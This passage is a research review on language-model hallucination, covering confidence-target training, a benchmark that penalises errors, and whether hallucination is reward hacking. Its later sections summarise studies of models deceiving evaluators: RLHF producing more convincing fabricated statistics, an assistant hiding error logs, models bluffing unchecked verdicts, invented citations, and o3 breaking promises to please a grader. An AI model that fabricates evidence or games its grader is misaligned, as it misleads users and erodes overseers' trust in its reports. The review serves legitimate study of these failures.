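Stated targets are useful only if a model changes its behavior in response to them. Wu and colleagues had tried to train this by writing random targets into the prompts and applying the matching penalties, but their model hallucinated about as often at every target. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026), He, He and colleagues traced this failure to dividing by the spread of scores, which Che and colleagues had found to distort the threshold. When a group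 has only two different scores, this division also cancels the difference between a target of 0.1 and one of 0.9, and most groups had only one or two different scores.

After He and colleagues removed the division, questions with high targets could dominate the training, because the penalty is 9 at a target t of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. They therefore multiplied all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b, and raised b from 0 to 1 during training. This shrinks the large penalties without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, because it scales the rewards for correct answers, errors and abstentions equally.

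Averaged over eight benchmarks, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters then abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at a target of 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with right-or-wrong rewards, with TruthRL's fixed penalty or with Wu and colleagues' method hardly changed their behavior between targets. Learning to abstain reduced the new model's ability only slightly. When it had to answer every question, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards.

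An accuracy of 81% is still short of a 90% target, and the method did worst on obscure facts. A larger model with 30 billion parameters met its targets on a set of difficult maths problems. But on a corrected version of SimpleQA, its accuracy fell an average of 37 percentage points short of the target, about as far as after right-or-wrong training. Although it abstained more often than the model with right-or-wrong training, the answers it gave were hardly more reliable.

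These results bear on an objection from Russ Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*. Abbott argues that developers train language models to produce fluent text, so there is no reason to expect them to tell true statements from false ones. Similarly, a 3D printer can make a detailed object without being able to judge whether it will work. On this view, penalising errors requires an ability the models don't have.

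Kalai and colleagues agree that pretraining text doesn't label statements as true or false. But a grader with an answer key supplies such labels, and He and colleagues' maths results show that a model can learn from them. Their SimpleQA results fit Abbott's view better, since the model seemed unable to pick out the few obscure facts it knew. However, GPT-5-mini could tell what it knew to some extent in the *Nature* test, where it was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer and on fewer than 10% of those it answered only when told to guess.

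### Scores when errors cost points

Since November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis has run a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, equal to the credit for a correct one, and abstaining scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%.

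In early results, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44, according to Artificial Analysis. The company then removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so later scores are not comparable with these. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which covers the new version, puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

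Right-or-wrong scoring would change this order. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its net score implies that it got about 22% wrong. Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 would lead Carbon by about nine points on accuracy, but it trails by eight when each wrong answer subtracts a point.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, not among all questions. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The 86% applies only to the remaining 43% of questions, so the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, or 0.65 for every correct answer. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* put that ratio at 1.51 because it applied the 86% to all questions. A low rate does not prove that a model knows much. In September,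 the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Errors now also count against models in a prominent general ranking. In the latest version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. If the hallucination score is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model with Carbon's results would gain from answering another question only if it were more than about 58% confident. Much of the rest of the index is coding and other tasks, where declining to try presumably earns nothing.

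Artificial Analysis has also given multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam an option to decline to answer, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted for existing tests. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon to selected users in September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's gains on the Intelligence Index partly to fewer hallucinations. Caution can therefore improve a model's place in a general ranking, though Google may have had other reasons to train the model to be cautious.

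## Whether hallucination is a way of pleasing the evaluator

A penalty for errors deters guessing only if the grader notices the errors. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer, catches a share q of the wrong ones, and pays the rest as if they were correct. If a caught error costs L points, a model that is right with probability p gains from answering when

p > 1 − 1/(q(1 + L))

With a penalty of L = 3, the threshold is still 75% if the grader catches every error. If the grader catches only one error in five, the threshold falls below zero, so even a model that is sure to be wrong gains on average by answering. The penalty would have to be 19 to bring the threshold back to 75%.

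Right-or-wrong scoring combines a good answer key with a bad scoring rule. A judge who takes an invented date for a real one is a different problem, and confidence targets don't solve it, because the matching penalties assume that the grader catches every error. Some critics think this problem explains much of hallucination. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well.
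2. A grader can score only what it can see.
3. Where the grader cannot check a claim, an invented claim scores as well as a true one.
4. A confident claim scores better than an admission of doubt.
5. So models learn to invent where the grader cannot check, and learn to admit doubt only as far as it pays.

*Paper close reading*, a 2026 LessWrong post about the abstract and introduction of Kalai and colleagues' paper, argues that training reinforces plausible falsehoods over "I don't know" because they can fool human graders and reward models. It makes an exception for cases where the model can expect the grader to know the answer. The post also suggests that Kalai and colleagues may not separate what the model doesn't know from what the grader doesn't know. A model might know the right answer and still learn to give a different one that the grader prefers.

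Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, place the argument in a wider theory of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Their survey attributes reward hacking to compression. A reward reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. If the grader rewards answers that merely look logical, a confident fake explanation scores higher than admitting uncertainty. However, most of the evidence they cite for this concerns written reasoning that doesn't match how a model reached its answer, not invented facts.

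The argument that hallucination is a way of pleasing the evaluator cannot explain the errors of base models, which no grader has scored. It also goes further than Schulman's remark that RLHF rewards what sounds convincing, because it requires graders to score an invented answer above an expression of doubt, and whether they do depends on the grader.

### What the evaluator believes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an evaluator who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever looks better given that belief. In one example, an assistant is asked to install software and can hide the error messages. If the log is empty, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. Hiding errors is therefore rewarded if the evaluator thinks it unlikely, while a more suspicious evaluator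 gives the assistant a reason to leave them visible.

Lang and colleagues consider cases where what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. They prove that if no behavior both looks best to the evaluator and is truly best, the behavior RLHF favors must have at least one of two faults. It may make the evaluator overestimate the results more than the best behavior would, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may sacrifice real value to stop the evaluator from underestimating the results, which they call overjustification. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next step.

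Applying the theorem to hallucination takes an extra step, because it is about hidden events and Lang and colleagues leave out the case where the model itself tells the evaluator what happened. But the evaluator's beliefs matter here too. Raters reward invention when they trust the model more than they should. A rater who knew that a model invents nine birthdays in ten would give little credit for a birthday, even without looking it up.

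### Convincing people without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small models to write programs and to answer questions about long passages, giving an argument for each answer. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge a program.

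RLHF hardly improved correctness, but evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Wen and colleagues looked at the tasks that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF. When the reward model was trained on general preferences, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers about passages before RLHF and 70.2% after. Their acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The models fabricated evidence before RLHF too, but their fabrications were more convincing afterwards. In one case, the model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with what Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause,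 not reinforcement learning itself.

Three researchers who began a follow-up project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI found serious problems in the code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but during training the model received only the first 482, which usually didn't contain the answer, so it had to guess. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it couldn't check the argument against the passage. When the researchers reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

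They then supplied the full passages, switched to a model that could read them, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they removed the added text but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but did not fall as the reward rose. It had fallen in their rerun of the original set-up, so the missing text alone does not explain the original result. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

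Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common outside the largest companies. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that others may define "unintended" differently.

If the reply is right, the experiment fits the critics' argument well, because it shows what a model can learn when the grader cannot check the model's answers. But it is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because the model usually lacked the information to answer correctly, so a better argument was almost the only way to raise its score.

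### A judge's opinion or a document check

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) compared graders more directly. They took two Qwen3 models that had completed their usual training and trained them further with reinforcement learning. One reward came from a language model that rated the overall quality of each answer from 0 to 10. Another was the share of an answer's claims that retrieved documents supported. Their own reward was 1 if a language model found no contradiction between the answer and the documents, and 0 otherwise.

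The table gives error rates in percent. For long answers, this is the share of claims that were wrong. For short answers, it is the share of questions the model answered wrongly when it was free to abstain.

| Reward | 8B model: long answers | 8B model: short answers | 4B model: long answers | 4B model: short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 66.2 | 68.7 |
| Judge's rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
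| Share of supported claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 62.2 |
| No contradiction | 37.5 | 27.6 | 37.7 | 41.9 |

Training on the judge's ratings made long answers slightly less accurate and short ones slightly more accurate. This is much less damage than one might expect from the critics' argument, though these models already made many errors. Still, factual accuracy had little effect on the judge's ratings. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1.

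Checking against documents helped far more, but the no-contradiction reward also changed the scoring rule by giving "I don't know" full marks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking. The reward for supported claims gives no special credit for abstaining, yet it produced most of the improvement on long answers, which suggests that checking itself matters. On the 4B model's short answers, it achieved much less than the no-contradiction reward, so rewarding abstention probably matters more there.

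The 8B model trained on the no-contradiction reward mostly left out false claims. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, going from 8.8 to 8.6.

Models can also exploit rewards that check their claims. The reward for supported claims encouraged vague statements that were trivially true, and the 8B model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The no-contradiction reward gives full marks to an invented detail about an obscure person if none of the retrieved documents contradicts it.

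### Invented references

A fake reference looks as good as a real one until somebody checks it, so references are a good way to test the critics' argument. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (November 2026) reported a study with preregistered predictions and methods. It used 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source.

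Naboulsi put these questions to three families of open models at four stages of training, from the base model to the finished one. On the questions with obscure sources, the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for finished models.

Most of this increase came before any grader had scored the models' answers, which fits Schulman's account of copying better than it fits the critics' view. Across all the questions, the odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times the base model's after behavior cloning and 17 times after preference training, with no further rise at the last stage. Base models also rarely cited anything, so their few fabrications are not a sign of honesty. In one family, 5% of the base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% of the finished model's.

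Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most on questions with obscure sources, where the incentive to invent a source should be strongest, but it didn't. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three models raised this to 83%, and the estimated rise was then slightly smaller on questions with obscure sources than on the others.

The clearest result came when Naboulsi asked for at least two citations. Fabrication rose from 34.2% to 73.7% of answers in models past the base stage but fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two changes. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect, so length doesn't explain the difference. With the three extra models, the difference was 41.5 points, although one of them, a base model from the Qwen family, also fabricated more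 when asked for sources.

A model that has learned to follow instructions, but can't look anything up, will invent sources when someone asks for them, even if it was never rewarded for deception. When the prompt instead said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers citing anything fell from 68% to 32%. *Paper close reading* reports a similar result from repeating Kalai and colleagues' birthday question. DeepSeek's default model invented a date three times, but admitted ignorance when the prompt offered that option.

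Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that used only surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It rated the finished model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs where both answers had the same number of citations. A grader that counted sources without looking them up would therefore favour the models that fabricate more. The study doesn't show that the graders used in training did this, and Naboulsi writes that finding out would require changing the reward during training.

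### Paying for a claim nobody checks

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) did change the reward, though not for references. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and a checker gives it a reward of r if the input works. If it answers "correct", it gets b without any check, so it always gets b when it bluffs by calling a buggy program correct.

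One program should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, but it multiplies the common difference by n − 2 instead of n − 1. For a first term of 1, a difference of 2 and n = 5, it returns 7, but the correct answer is 9. A model that answers "buggy" and gives these numbers has proved that the program is wrong.

Let p be the share of the model's attempted proofs that the checker accepts. An honest attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b, so honesty has the higher expected reward when

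pr/b > 1

For one of the code models, p was 0.735 before reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 for both verdicts, an honest attempt gets 0.735 on average and the bluff gets 1. If the reward for a working counterexample is 2, the honest attempt gets 1.47 on average, which is more than the bluff gets.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the condition on code, logic puzzles and school maths. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, which they define as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. Runs with a ratio well below 1 generally did. Just below 1, the result depended on whether the model's proofs improved before it stopped attempting them, which is the race the paper's title refers to.

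A control experiment tested this explanation by rewarding honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The average reward started out the same as with a real checker, but getting better at proofs did not increase it. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the models with a real checker ended up honest and two were undecided, while all nine with random rewards collapsed. This is good evidence that checking preserves honesty partly by rewarding improvement.

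Training on correct programs strengthens the tendency to call a program correct, which is also the bluff on buggy programs. Models trained just above the threshold therefore became less honest at first and recovered later. If the reward for the honest verdict on buggy programs is too high, models learn the opposite error and find fault with working code. At a ratio of 2, both code models still recognised correct programs about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, the share of correct programs they called correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

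In the maths task, the unchecked claim was "I don't know", and the models that collapsed said this about problems they could often solve. Training can therefore reward false doubt as easily as false confidence when the claim isn't checked.

These experiments support the central step in the critics' argument, that reliably rewarding an unchecked claim can train a model to make that claim instead of giving a riskier honest answer. But Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded the bluff on every buggy program by design, and the largest model had only 3.8 billion parameters. A wrong verdict on a program the model can read also differs from an invented fact about a person it has never read about.

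A model can learn to bluff like this without any notion of a grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke a promise 87% of the time when further training had taught it that its grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. However, they tested promise-keeping and coding style, not hallucination.

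Bottman and Oblomkov also found that the collapsed models still distinguished true from false internally, though their answers no longer reflected it. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to detect whether a logic puzzle's conclusion followed from the given facts. When they applied the same probe to ten collapsed models, it still ranked a pair of puzzles, one of each kind, correctly 92% to 99% of the time. However, the scores had shifted, so with its original cut-off the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles whose conclusion didn't follow.

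It is less clear that models keep such a distinction when they invent references. In one small model, Naboulsi found that a probe trained on citations could tell a real citation from a fabricated one in 89% of pairs on new questions. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance at this. Naboulsi warns that even the first probe's success doesn't show that the model knows a citation is fake.
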